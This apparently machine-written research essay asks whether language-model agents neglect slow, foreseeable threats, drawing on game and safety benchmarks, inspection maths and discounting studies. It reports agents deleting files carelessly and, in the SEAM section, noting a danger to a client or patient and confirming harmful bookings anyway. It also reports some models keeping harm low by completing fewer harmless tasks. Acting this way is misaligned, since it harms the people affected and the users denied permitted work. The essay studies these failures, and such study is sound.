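# Do language model agents neglect slow, foreseeable threats?

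## What it means to neglect a slow, foreseeable threat

In *CivBench* (Andrews, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026), language models played the strategy game Civilization VI against its built-in opponents and lost 20 of 23 games. In 8 of those losses, the model could have looked up a rival's coming victory at least 20 turns before the end, but it did not check for one in the last 20 turns.

Language models now work through tasks of hundreds or thousands of steps, and defeats like these raise the question of whether they neglect dangers that build up gradually and are easy to detect. The question also applies outside games. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) describes a model that runs out of disk space while working on a software project and frees some by emptying the largest directory it finds. Disks usually fill gradually, and a single command shows how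 much space is left. If the model had checked an hour earlier, it might have had time to remove temporary files and keep everything that mattered.

### Agents, harnesses and horizons

A language model on its own takes in text and continues it. An agent is a language model that acts over many steps by calling tools and reading the results. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". On each pass through the loop, the model writes a tool call, a short structured request, such as to read a file or end a turn. Software carries out the request and adds the result to the text the model reads next.

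A model's context window is the most text it can process at once, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). The model can use only the text in this window and what it learned in training. If an agent never looks up a rival's progress, and nothing else adds that information to the window, the rival's progress does not affect the agent's next move.

Long tasks often outgrow the model's context window. A common remedy is compaction, in which the model summarises its history and continues from the summary. Anthropic warns that overly aggressive compaction can lose "subtle but critical context whose importance only becomes apparent later", and the early signs of a slow threat fit that description. A rival's small lead at turn 80 can seem too minor to keep in the summary, but the agent needs it at turn 120 to see that the lead has doubled. Keeping the full history doesn't solve the problem,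 because models recall particular facts less accurately as the window fills. Checking on a threat therefore has a drawback even when the task doesn't penalise it, since each result takes up space in the window.

The harness is the software around a model that supplies its tools, instructions and memory, though some definitions are broader than others. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* limits it to the loop that calls the model and routes its tool calls, while *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) includes everything that determines what the model sees, where the system stores its state, how it recovers from failures and when it may stop. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) defines a harness by its aim, which is to give the model all the useful context at every step and nothing irrelevant or misleading. By that standard, a harness that doesn't show the model a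 growing danger is partly responsible for the resulting loss. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, provides some evidence for this view, reporting as a recurring finding that the same model completes longer tasks in a better harness.

Horizon is the length of a task. Chen and colleagues distinguish it from the size of the model's context window and the whole system's long-term memory, which people often confuse with it. A model with a short window can still carry out a long task if the harness summarises aggressively enough. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) measures horizon by the fewest actions an ideal agent would need, so buying a pair of headphones online counts as eight actions even if a real agent takes more. This separates the difficulty of the task from the agent's performance. But a threat keeps growing while the agent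 makes mistakes, so the relevant length for threats is the number of steps, turns or simulated days the task actually takes.

### Slow, foreseeable threats

A slow, foreseeable threat has three properties. It grows over many steps, so some time passes between the first detectable sign and the loss. The agent can find evidence of it before the loss, using a tool it has and is allowed to use. And the longer the agent delays, the more resources a response takes or the less harm it prevents.

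Other dangers lack one or more of these. If a server fails without any prior sign, only protection already in place could have helped, because checks would have found nothing. If no tool reports a rival's plans, the agent needs a better tool. An outage that has the same one-in-a-thousand chance of striking every day is improbable but gives the agent no trend to watch, so the agent can only choose whether to keep a reserve. If waiting does no harm, putting the matter off is sensible.

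Whether a danger is foreseeable also depends on who is inspecting and what tools they have. Wenbin Wang's chapter on industrial maintenance, *Delay Time Modelling*, gives the example of a car exhaust. If the support bracket rusts through, the driver has almost no warning, because drivers rarely look under the car, but a mechanic could have found the rust weeks or months before. If the securing bolts work loose instead, the driver feels the vibration for days or weeks. Similarly, an agent may be able to foresee a danger only by running one particular query, even if a person would notice it on the screen. Anyone who blames the agent first needs to establish that the query existed and would have shown the danger in time.

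A good response has four steps: look, recognise, decide and act. The agent looks by calling the tool that would show the danger. It then has to recognise the danger in the result, which often takes two readings when the threat is slow, since a disk that is 70 per cent full is alarming mainly if it was 40 per cent full an hour ago. Next, it decides whether a countermeasure is worth more than the other things it could do with its next few turns. Finally, it acts by carrying the countermeasure through, for as many turns as that takes, even though other work also needs its attention.

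Failure at any of the four steps leads to the same loss. An agent that completes each step 90% of the time, independently, completes all four only about two-thirds of the time. The final result does not show which step failed. Chen and colleagues find the same problem across research on long tasks, where a single pass-or-fail result becomes less informative as the horizon grows. A log of tool calls is more informative about looking and acting, because it shows which calls the agent made and which it omitted. For recognition and decision, the only evidence is usually the model's written reasoning, which may be incomplete.

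### When inaction is a mistake

An agent can lose to a threat it was right to ignore. Resources spent on defence are resources taken from the task, and an agent that prepared for everything would finish nothing. A simple standard compares the expected benefit of preparing with its cost. Let p be the probability of the loss if the agent does nothing, L the size of the loss, e the share of the loss that preparation would avert, and C the cost of preparing, in the same units as L. The agent should prepare if

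p × L × e > C.

Suppose a threat has probability p = 0.3 of causing a loss L = 100, and preparation uses C = 10 units of resources to avert a fraction e = 0.5 of that loss. Preparation then averts 0.3 × 100 × 0.5 = 15 on average, for a net gain of 5, so doing nothing is a mistake. The break-even probability is C/(L × e) = 0.2. At p = 0.05, preparation averts only 2.5 on average, so the agent should not prepare. It will still suffer the loss in about one game in twenty, and an observer who sees only that game may call it negligent.

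The value of p should be the one that the evidence available at the time would have supported, since hindsight puts it too high. Having seen no reason to worry does not excuse an agent that never looked if looking would have taken little effort. Where no countermeasure would have worked, e is zero, and failing to prepare did no harm. Andrews and colleagues do not establish that more checks would have prevented the eight defeats, so those games show a failure to look but not how much harm it did.

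The comparison so far is between preparing now and never preparing, but an agent can often wait for better information. Suppose the agent will later learn whether the threat is real, and responding then would work as well and cost the same as responding now. If it waits, it spends 10 to save 50 in the 30 per cent of cases where the threat is real, and spends nothing otherwise. The expected gain from waiting is 0.3 × (50 − 10) = 12, against 5 for preparing now. Waiting is better, even though preparing now also passes the test.

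Delay reduces that advantage. If the late response still costs 10, waiting remains the better choice as long as that response averts more than about 27 per cent of the loss. If the cost has doubled to 20 by then, the response must avert more than about 37 per cent. The third property of a slow threat, the rising cost of response, therefore limits how long an agent may reasonably wait.

The gain from waiting also depends on the agent checking the threat again. If it does so in time with probability q, the gain falls from 12 to 12 × q, and if q is below about 0.42, the agent would do better to prepare at the start. Prudent waiting and neglect can look identical from outside for many turns, but they differ in whether the agent keeps checking.

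### How often to check

Maintenance engineers have worked on the same problem for decades. They use the term "delay time" for the period between when an inspection could first reveal a defect and when the failure occurs. *Delay Time Models of Industrial Inspection Maintenance Problems* (Christer and Waller, 1984) applied the idea to factory equipment, and Wang describes the delay as a "window of opportunity" for preventing the failure. An inspection can catch the defect during this window but not before it, when the defect is not yet detectable.

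The warning window w is the number of turns between when a threat can first be detected and when the loss occurs. The response time r is the number of turns a countermeasure takes to work once the agent has begun it. A check in the last r turns of the window comes too late, so only checks in the first w − r turns are useful. To guarantee a response in time, the agent must therefore check at least every w − r turns. If it checks at a longer regular interval d, and the threat is equally likely to become detectable at any point between two checks, the chance of a timely check is (w − r)/d. If r is as long as w or longer, no schedule of checks is enough, and the agent must begin preparing before the threat can be detected.

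With a warning window of 20 turns and a response time of 10, the agent must check within the first 10 turns of the window to respond in time. The last column of the table below applies the chance of a timely check to the earlier example, where waiting was worth at most 12 and preparing at once was worth 5.

| Turns between checks (d) | Chance of a timely check | Expected gain from waiting |
|---|---|---|
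| 10 | 100% | 12 |
| 20 | 50% | 6 |
| 50 | 20% | 2.4 |

An agent that checks every 20 turns never lets a whole warning window pass without a check, but half the time it checks too late. At 50 turns it should not be waiting at all. These figures also assume regular checks. If checks fall at random moments and average one every 10 turns, the chance of a timely one is about 63 per cent, because random checks bunch together and leave long gaps.

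The guarantee depends on the agent recognising the threat whenever it looks. For machines, Wang reports that almost none of the case studies of delay time supported the assumption of perfect inspection. The usual remedy is to inspect more often. Gary West, a maintenance specialist writing for Reliabilityweb, gives the conventional interval as half the warning period, but for dangerous faults he recommends a formula from the US Naval Air Systems Command. If one inspection catches the fault with probability θ, and P is the acceptable chance of missing it in every inspection, the number of inspections needed within the warning period is ln(P)/ln(1 − θ). West applies the formula to a structure whose bolts loosen over two years until it collapses. With θ = 0.9 and P = 0.00001, the structure needs five inspections, or one every 0.4 years.

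If an agent recognises the threat in 70 per cent of its checks, and the chance of missing it every time must be no more than 5 per cent, the formula gives three checks within the useful 10 turns. Three may be too few, because the formula assumes the checks are independent, and a model that misreads one report may well misread the next in the same way.

More checks also use more time and context. If a task runs for 300 turns and each check uses 0.1 in the units of the example, checking every 10 turns uses 3 in total and leaves 9 of the gain of 12. Checking every 3 turns uses 10 and leaves only 2, which is worse than preparing at once and never checking. Wang studies the same trade-off in a factory where an inspection and a breakdown each stop work for 30 minutes. Defects arise twice a day, take about a month on average to cause a breakdown, and show up in 70 per cent of inspections. The plant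 loses the least time when engineers inspect it weekly. An agent can thus go wrong by monitoring too much as well as too little, and a low rate of checking is evidence of neglect only when judged against the warning window, the response time, and the time and context each check uses.

### Four explanations

There are four main explanations for why agents lose to slow, foreseeable threats. The simplest is that they do not check for the threat, so the evidence never enters the context window, as may have happened in the eight CivBench defeats where the agent made no late check. Another is that they see the threat, and can even state the right response, but do not carry it out. A third is that they favour near-term gains and give a loss less weight the later it comes, which economists call discounting. The last is that agents have a general weakness at long tasks, which affects how they handle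 threats too, because small errors compound over many dependent steps, as Wang and colleagues argue.

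## The view that agents see the threat and do not act

In 12 of the 20 CivBench defeats, the agent checked victory progress at least once in the last 20 turns. On this view, an agent can read that a rival is close to winning and keep building libraries instead of responding to the threat.

At most, those 12 games fit this description, and the true number may be much lower. Andrews and colleagues counted any check in the window, including one made on the final turn, when nothing could have helped. Some agents may also have looked in time but misread the report, or had no defence left against a rival who was far ahead. Showing that an agent saw the threat and failed to act requires a record of both what it intended and what it then did.

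### Stated plans and later actions

CivBench provides both. The agent keeps a diary in which it lists, each turn, concrete actions for the next 5 to 10 turns. Andrews and colleagues compared these commitments with the actions that followed, using a measure they call RAG@K, after "reflection-action gap":

RAG@K = (Y + 0.5 × P) / N

N is the number of commitments, Y is the number the agent executed within K turns, and P is the number it executed in part. Despite the name, a higher score means better follow-through. Suppose an agent commits to ten actions. Over the next ten turns, it completes four, partly completes three and never starts the other three. Its RAG@10 is (4 + 1.5)/10, or 55 per cent. An agent that completed five, partly completed one and ignored four would get the same score.

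| Model | Score at 5 turns | Score at 10 turns | Score at 20 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.6% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 44.1% | 63.2% | 66.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.0% | 65.8% | 68.4% |
| All three pooled | 40.8% | 57.7% | 63.4% |

The confidence intervals for the three models overlap at ten turns, so the table does not support a ranking. Lengthening the window from 5 to 10 turns adds 17 points to the pooled score, but going from 10 to 20 turns adds less than 6. If the agents were merely slow, the extra ten turns should have picked up many of the missing actions. After 20 turns the agents had still not executed 27.5 per cent of their commitments, and had executed another 18.3 per cent only in part.

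These figures come from 142 commitments in 27 diary entries across 13 games. The researchers chose entries from the early, middle and late game rather than at random. Another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, extracted and labelled the commitments. One of the researchers then independently labelled 100 of them and agreed with the model on 92, a kappa of 0.87, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The labels therefore look reliable, but a different choice of games could change the percentages a good deal. It is also hard to say how low 58 per cent is, because Andrews and colleagues ran no scripted player through the same interface for comparison, and people leave many of their intentions unfulfilled too.

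### Why an agent might drop a commitment

Dropping a plan is sometimes the right decision. If an agent plans to send a settler east and then finds hostile units there, it should keep the settler at home, but RAG@K counts the commitment as unexecuted. Andrews and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot distinguish poor follow-through from sensible replanning. Following a plan can also do harm. Hirzel and Jabbarvand (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, examined 21,120 runs of a coding agent under eight variations of its instructed plan and found that a poor plan hurt performance more than having no plan. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) treats choosing an unsuitable plan and failing to execute a plan as separate faults. To separate them in CivBench, someone would have to judge whether each dropped commitment still made sense given what the agent had learned since.

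Agents may also forget their plans. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) reports an experiment in which agents played interactive games for 200 to 400 actions while separate software stored their commitments. The agents abandoned none of their plans with this software in place, but when the researchers removed it and changed nothing else, the agents abandoned their plans on essentially every occasion. The experiment had only three runs per condition, and one of the runs without the software produced no usable measurement, but the effect is large enough to take seriously. CivBench agents face the same risk, because once a diary entry has dropped out of the context window, they can see it again only by calling a tool to reread it.

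Psychologists use the term prospective memory for remembering to do something later. *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) adopts a division of it into forming, retaining, initiating and executing an intention. *PM-Bench* (2026) tests whether agents carry out, update or withhold a stored intention at the right moment. An agent that fails at retention has forgotten what it meant to do by the time it should act. This differs from knowing and not acting, although RAG@K scores both failures the same way.

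The diary may make the gap between agents' plans and actions look larger than it is. Under CivBench's standing instructions, the playbook, agents must write specific plans every turn, and an agent that has to fill in a planning field may list actions it considers low priority. The scores therefore measure how well agents carry out plans they were told to write, and may not apply to plans they make on their own.

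The largest difficulty in applying this evidence to threats is that the commitments were not limited to them. Under the playbook, the agent commits to "specific builds, moves, research targets", which are mostly matters of ordinary development, and Andrews and colleagues give no separate score for commitments that concern threats. Their examples of unexecuted commitments are to build campuses in new cities, to found a second city and to check victory progress. Only the check concerns a rival, and it shows that failing to look and failing to act on a decision can overlap. The agent decided to check and did not do so, but a log of tool calls would show only that the check was missing. Some of the eight defeats in which the agent never checked near the end could have the same cause.

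### The knowing-doing gap in simpler tasks

Researchers had noticed the general pattern before CivBench. *BALROG* (2024) tested models on six games and found that they did reasonably well on the easier ones but were very far from solving the hardest, the dungeon game NetHack. Andrews and colleagues cite it for the finding that models can explain strategies they do not execute. In a game as complicated as NetHack, however, the correct move is often unclear, and a model that recites good general advice may not know how to apply it to the current position.

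Simpler tasks avoid this problem because the researcher can calculate the best action. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) used tic-tac-toe and bandit problems, in which a player chooses repeatedly among options with unknown rewards. They studied three failures: greediness, or settling too early on the action with the best results so far; frequency bias, or repeating the actions that appear most often in the context; and the knowing-doing gap, which they define as the inability to act effectively on knowledge the model has. They then used reinforcement learning to train the models on reasoning the models had generated. After training, the models explored more and the knowing-doing gap narrowed. Training can therefore improve how well a model acts on what it knows, at least in short tasks with fixed rules.

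*PaperGuide* (2026) later used the same kind of test and found a large gap. Each model faced 64 separate problems of 50 steps. At each step it had to calculate a score for each of three options and then pick one. The scores determine the best option, so a wrong pick after a correct calculation is a clear case of knowing and not doing. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small general-purpose model, reasoned correctly on 13.7 per cent of steps and chose correctly on only 41.6 per cent of those. PaperGuide-7B, a model trained for reading scientific papers, reasoned correctly on 16.5 per cent of steps and chose correctly on 50.3 per cent of those. Both models often failed to act on a correct answer, but on more than four steps in five they had none to act on, so ignorance was a bigger problem than the knowing-doing gap.

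In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, navigate a small grid in which it had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. Over 3,194 decisions, they used classifiers that read the model's internal activity to estimate its belief about its current state, and used its past moves to estimate how it valued each position. The belief-action gap is the value lost by the model's move compared with the best single move given its estimated belief. The gap averaged 0.467 when the researchers forced an immediate answer and 0.268 after the model had reasoned.

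After reasoning, the model's moves fitted the estimated belief better, but the classifiers recovered its location less accurately than before, so the improvement did not come from a clearer picture of the grid. In three illustrative failures, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its chosen direction and moved into the wall anyway. The averages deserve some caution because the estimate of the model's values was poor, and part of the measured gap may be error in that estimate. It predicted 29.2 per cent of held-out moves before reasoning and 45.2 per cent after, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing among four directions.

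### Risk knowledge and risky actions

None of these tasks involves danger. In *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) built three tests from the same set of risky situations to find out at what stage agents fail to act safely. They started with 934 agent runs in a simulated environment with 311 tools, kept those in which the agent had done something risky, and removed duplicates and unsuitable cases, which left 328. In one example, similar to the full disk described earlier, a user asks for help freeing up space and the agent deletes files without checking whether they matter.

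The knowledge test describes the situation and the action in general terms and asks whether the action is risky. The identification test shows the model the actual record of the run and asks the same question. The execution test puts the model in the agent's position just before the risky action and lets it choose what to do next. Across nine models, the results fell at each stage:

| Test | Lowest pass rate | Highest pass rate |
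|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 98.5% | 99.7% |
| Identification | 60.4% | 88.4% |
| Execution | 4.9% | 25.6% |

The gap between identifying a threat and acting on it was no smaller in more capable models, or in DeepSeek-R1, which was trained to reason at length before it answers.

The design makes this gap look larger than it would be in ordinary use. All 328 cases came from runs that had already gone wrong, so an average pass rate of 13 per cent does not mean that agents behave dangerously in 87 per cent of tasks. Every case was risky, so a model that answered "yes" to every question would have passed the first two tests perfectly. The standard for execution was also stricter, since a pass required the top safety score from another language model.

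The result also may not show that agents knowingly fail to act, because asking whether an action is risky draws the model's attention to risk, and an agent in the middle of a task is not asked. It may be able to identify deleting unchecked files as dangerous and still not recognise that it is about to do so. Adding safety guidelines to the agent's instructions raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's pass rate on the execution test from 18.3 to 55.2 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1's from 15.6 to 69.2 per cent, so the models were capable of much of the safe behaviour they had not shown. The improvement does not show whether the guidelines helped the models to notice the danger or to act on it after noticing it.

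*SEAM* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark, comes closer to separating noticing from acting. It gives agents office tasks in which no single screen shows anything harmful. In one, a colleague asks the agent to book a spa session for a client. One page gives the hot tub's temperature as 40 °C, and another records that the client is pregnant and has been advised to avoid water above 38 °C. Each task also has a harmless version (in this case, the tub is at 32 °C), so an agent cannot score well by refusing everything. Server logs record which pages the agent opened and what it booked.

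When the page containing the decisive fact was on the path of the task, general-purpose open-weight and flagship models opened it in at least 99.3 per cent of runs. They still completed the harmful booking in 17.5 to 91.6 per cent of runs. Zhou and colleagues then showed models the same pages and asked whether to proceed. With reasoning turned on, the models answered "stop" for 90 to 97 per cent of the harmful tasks and 9 to 15 per cent of their harmless counterparts. They also answered "stop" for 81 to 89 per cent of the harmful bookings they had made as agents.

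The agents' reasoning shows that they sometimes noticed the danger and went ahead. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, with reasoning turned off, did not mention the decisive fact in 98.8 per cent of its harmful runs. An updated version of the model, with reasoning on, wrote down the conflict in 81 to 87 per cent of its harmful runs and confirmed the booking anyway. In one case the agent noted that an MRI scan is dangerous for a patient with a pacemaker, called this a potential safety issue and went ahead. Written reasoning may not reflect what drives a model's choice, but these runs are the most direct evidence available that an agent can recognise a danger, unprompted, and not act on it.

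These failures are also far from universal. The five configurations of proprietary models that Zhou and colleagues tested made the harmful booking in at most 3.6 per cent of runs. Three of the five kept their rates low partly by doing less, completing between 24 and 66 per cent of the harmless tasks. But Claude Opus 5.5 at low effort completed 78.4 per cent of the harmless tasks and made no harmful bookings, and GPT-6.1 Sol at low effort completed 83.6 per cent and made the harmful booking in 3.6 per cent of runs. Language model agents therefore do not inevitably fail this way, and results from the models in CivBench, which date from the spring of 2026, may not hold for their successors.

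Other evidence suggests that agents more often fail to recognise a danger than recognise it and fail to act. In *AURA-Eval*, Shang, Androna and colleagues (2026) stopped agents at decisive moments in 1,249 scenarios and had 20 models produce the next thought and action. The most common unsafe pattern was for a model to show no awareness of the risk in its thought and then carry out the request. Models acted more safely when they spelled out the danger, but even then about half the actions of one small model, Llama-3.1-8B, were unsafe. The labels for awareness are less reliable than those for safety because human annotators often disagreed about them.

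Shang and colleagues also found that agents act unsafely more often when acting safely would stop them from finishing their task. Frontier models acted unsafely in 5 to 7 per cent of cases where they could act safely and still finish, and in 27 to 40 per cent of cases where doing what the user asked would itself have caused the harm. Responding to a slow threat often sets back an agent's plan too, as when it builds walls or cancels a space programme to fight a war. Agents may therefore fail to respond most often when responding would be most disruptive.

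### Whether warnings in particular go unheeded

In all the scenarios used by Tang, Zhou and Shang, the agent is about to cause harm itself, and the safe response is usually to stop, ask or choose another option. A slow threat, such as a rival's growing lead or a filling disk, does harm if the agent just carries on, so the agent has to begin something new and keep at it for many turns. An agent could be good at one kind of response and bad at the other.

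One of SEAM's results bears on delay. Zhou and colleagues paused some runs at the final confirmation page and asked the agent whether to proceed. When the decisive fact was in the record on the booking site, the agent answered "stop" in 29 to 45 per cent of harmful tasks. When the agent had read the fact several screens earlier, in an email, it answered "stop" in only 2 to 14 per cent. The tasks take at least 10 to 12 steps. If a fact can lose influence within so few steps, a warning at turn 150 of a long game may have little effect by turn 170, even if the agent understood it at the time.

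Where a warning appears also matters. Harm occurred in 0.9 to 17.0 per cent of runs when the sentence describing the danger was in the user's instruction, and in 7.4 to 58.3 per cent when the agent read the same sentence on screen in a colleague's email. Most warnings of slow threats reach an agent as the email did, in text it reads during the task. Agents may give such text less weight than instructions, with good reason, because an agent that obeyed everything it read would be easy to hijack.

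But this weakness extends beyond warnings. In a control experiment, Zhou and colleagues replaced safety limits with budget limits of the same form, such as a cap of £250 on a tour in place of a maximum altitude. When the limit appeared only on screen, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash broke the budget in 100 per cent of runs without reasoning and 92.6 per cent with it. It broke the matching safety limits in 82.3 and 52.6 per cent of runs. The agent thus heeded safety limits somewhat more than budget limits, and it would have done the opposite if it were especially prone to ignoring warnings. The comparison is imperfect because the agent often broke the budget even when the user had stated it, as if the cap were negotiable.

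A test of whether agents neglect warnings in particular would have to compare warnings with other information that calls for equally valuable action. For example, an agent might learn, through the same tool and at the same point in the game, either that a rival will win in 30 turns unless the agent builds an army, or that a city site will be very valuable if the agent builds settlers within 30 turns. Both responses should take the same resources and have the same expected benefit, and the agent should still be able to respond when it gets the information. If it acts on 60 per cent of the opportunities but only 30 per cent of the warnings, and can state the right response in both cases, it neglects warnings. If it acts on 60 per cent of each, it has a general problem with follow-through, which does the most visible damage when the agent faces a threat.

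The scoring also has to distinguish acknowledging a warning from heeding it. AgentAbstain (2026) includes tasks in which the agent discovers partway through that continuing would be harmful, such as when it finds a legal hold on files it is about to delete. An agent that mentions the risk in a footnote and carries on gets no credit. An equivalent rule for slow threats would count a warning as heeded only if the agent starts a suitable countermeasure in time and continues it until it takes effect.

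Sorting the diary commitments in CivBench's published logs into those that respond to a threat and those that do not, and scoring each group separately, could give a first estimate. The existing sample is probably too small, though. If 20 of the 142 commitments concerned threats and the agents carried out half of those 20, the margin of error on that score would be about 22 percentage points in either direction, which could hide a substantial difference between the two groups.

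## The view that agents favour near-term gains

An agent that reads a warning and goes on building libraries may value the libraries more than averting the threat. It may also pick whatever looks best for the next step without working out where that leads, or foresee the loss but give it little weight because it is many turns away. Lookahead would help an agent that doesn't work out the consequences, but not one that foresees them and discounts them.

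### Choosing the best-looking next step

In *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that step-by-step reasoning makes agents greedy. They say the model scores each available action by how good it looks from the current position and picks the highest-scoring one, even though that score need not reflect what happens later.

The earlier example of preparing for a threat shows the problem. Suppose a city can build either a library or walls. The library brings an immediate gain of 10, and the walls bring none. A rival may attack later, and walls would reduce the expected loss from 30 to 15.

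| First build | Gain now | Expected loss later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Library | 10 | 30 | −20 |
| Walls | 0 | 15 | −15 |

An agent that compares only immediate gains builds the library and ends up 5 worse off on average. Wang and colleagues use a similar two-step tree to prove that the shortfall from greedy choice has no upper limit. Neither first action gives an immediate reward, but the one with the lower score leads to a reward of M and the other leads to nothing. The scores do not depend on M, so a larger M increases what the agent misses without changing its choice. Beam search, which keeps the few highest-scoring partial plans instead of one, has the same weakness. If the agent keeps B plans, B + 1 decoys with higher scores are enough to eliminate the good plan at the first step.

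Greedy decision-making could also explain why agents do not check on their rivals. Looking up a rival's progress changes nothing on the map, so an agent that scores actions by their immediate effect will rarely rank it first. The same fault could therefore cause both the defeats in which the agent never looked and those in which it looked but did nothing.

To test the argument, Wang and colleagues had language models answer questions by moving through a network of linked facts. They gave the agents a part of the network that always contained a route to the answer, so the agents did not lack information. They also set traps, first moves that scored well but led away from the answer. They compared greedy choice and beam search with a simple lookahead, which simulates a few steps before choosing, and their own remedy, FLARE. For each action, FLARE simulates several possible futures, has a language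 model score each one as a whole, and credits the score to the action that began that future. The agent then takes one step and plans again.

| Method | Took the trap at the first step | Recovered after its first error |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy choice | 55.6% | 5.4% |
| Beam search | 71.9% | 11.4% |
| Simple lookahead | 23.6% | 22.4% |
| FLARE | 17.8% | 29.7% |

When the researchers forced a correct first move, all the methods did equally well, and when they forced the trap, all of them failed. The first move therefore accounted for most of the difference between them. On the hardest of three question sets, FLARE raised average accuracy from 59.8 to 71.8 per cent.

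These gains may not carry over to slow threats, because FLARE looks only three steps ahead by default and would miss a loss 20 turns away. Wang and colleagues also prove that, in some tasks of H steps, an agent that looks k steps ahead falls short of the best result by at least (H − 1)/(k + 1), rounded down, times the largest reward available in a single step. In a 300-turn game, that is 74 times the largest reward for an agent that looks 3 steps ahead, and 14 times for one that looks 20 ahead. This is a worst case, but it arises when the important consequences lie just beyond the steps the agent considers, as those of a slow threat often do.

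The theory also assumes what is most in dispute, that reasoning models score steps by their immediate appeal. A model that writes "if I build the library, the rival wins by turn 170" is looking ahead, even though it runs no separate search. Wang and colleagues' own results suggest that training can produce much of this foresight. In ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, ordinary prompting succeeded 61.3 per cent of the time and FLARE 77.8 per cent. A model trained by reinforcement learning to think before acting reached 77.4 per cent without FLARE. The experiments on linked facts used older Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o models, and current models may fall into such traps much less often.

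### Exponential and hyperbolic discounting

An agent that looks ahead perfectly well may still neglect a threat if it discounts the future. Let D(t) be the share of its full value that an outcome keeps when it is t turns away. Under exponential discounting, the form that reinforcement learning normally uses,

D(t) = δ^t,

where δ is a number between 0 and 1. The outcome loses the same proportion of its remaining value with each turn of delay. Under hyperbolic discounting,

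D(t) = 1/(1 + kt),

where a larger k means steeper discounting. The value falls quickly at first and then more slowly. The table compares the two with δ = 0.966 and k = 0.05, which make both curves reach one half at 20 turns.

| Delay in turns | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 84% | 80% |
| 10 | 71% | 67% |
| 20 | 50% | 50% |
| 40 | 25% | 33% |
| 60 | 13% | 25% |
| 100 | 3% | 17% |

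Suppose the walls avert their expected loss of 15 after 20 turns, while the library yields its 10 at once. On either curve the walls are worth only 7.5 to the agent now, so it builds the library. It would build the walls only if D(20) were above two-thirds. Under exponential discounting, the discount must then be less than about 2 per cent per turn, so even mild impatience can lead to neglect if the agent applies it to every turn.

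The curves lead to different choices when the agent plans in advance. Suppose it is deciding what to build 40 turns from now, so the library's benefit is 40 turns away and the walls' benefit is 60 turns away. An exponential agent values them at 2.5 and 1.9 and plans to build the library. A hyperbolic agent values them at 3.3 and 3.75 and plans to build the walls. But when the time comes, the hyperbolic agent values the library at 10 and the walls at 7.5, so it builds the library. People show the same kind of reversal. In an agent's diary and log, this reversal would look like a gap between knowing and doing, even though the agent chose what it preferred at each moment.

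### What models choose when offered money

Researchers usually measure discounting by offering a model a smaller sum soon or a larger sum later and finding the point at which it switches. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) had models choose between $1,000 now and amounts from $500 to $30,000 after delays of 1 to 60 months. For each delay, they fitted a curve to the model's choices to find its indifference point, the later sum it valued as much as $1,000 now. A model indifferent between $1,000 now and $1,250 in a year would value money a year away at 80 per cent (1,000/1,250) of the same sum now.

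GPT-4o's choices followed a hyperbolic curve closely and an exponential curve poorly. The hyperbolic fit was better for larger models. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that larger models place considerable weight on the future, but the shape of the curve cannot establish this, because a hyperbolic curve may be steep or shallow depending on the discount parameter k. Their main analysis also covers only models whose choices produced a consistent curve.

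Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2025), in *EconEvals*, measured more directly how steeply models discount future gains. They repeatedly asked three models to choose between $100 now and a different sum later, then calculated the yearly interest rate that best fit their answers. The rate was 11.9 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 8.0 per cent for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 7.0 per cent for GPT-4o.

These rates are far too low to explain neglect in most agent tasks. In the example, the agent leaves the walls unbuilt only if the delay removes at least a third of their value. At 11.9 per cent a year, the delay would have to last about 3.6 years. Over a one-day run, the discount is about 0.03 per cent. Even if the model treated each turn as a month, a delay of 20 turns would remove only about 17 per cent, and the walls would still be the better choice. The discounting explanation works only if the model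 treats turns as much longer periods, or if it is much less patient in tasks than in questions about money.

Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) likewise found small models more patient than people in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*. On a standard 27-item questionnaire, the models' discount rate k was below 0.005 per day, compared with about 0.013 for people. At those rates, a payment due in 30 days is worth at least 87 per cent of its full value to the models and about 72 per cent to a person.

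The same models could still make poor decisions about time. Rios-Sialer and colleagues asked 30 models to choose between $20,000 in six months and $100,000 or more in ten years, sometimes with a deadline. When the deadline was one to five years away, only the smaller sum could arrive in time. Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, nevertheless chose the ten-year option 47 to 53 per cent of the time, largely because of the order in which the options appeared. Several leading models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4, chose correctly at least 95 per cent of the time.

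Qwen3-4B wrongly chose the later payment, so impatience cannot explain its mistake. A similar mistake could still harm an agent facing a threat. For example, the agent might start a countermeasure that takes 30 turns to work when the loss is 20 turns away.

*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) found that another version of Qwen3-4B, which reasons before answering, required less extra money to wait as the delay grew longer. The larger Qwen3-8B required more for longer delays, as expected, but discounted only weakly over short delays.

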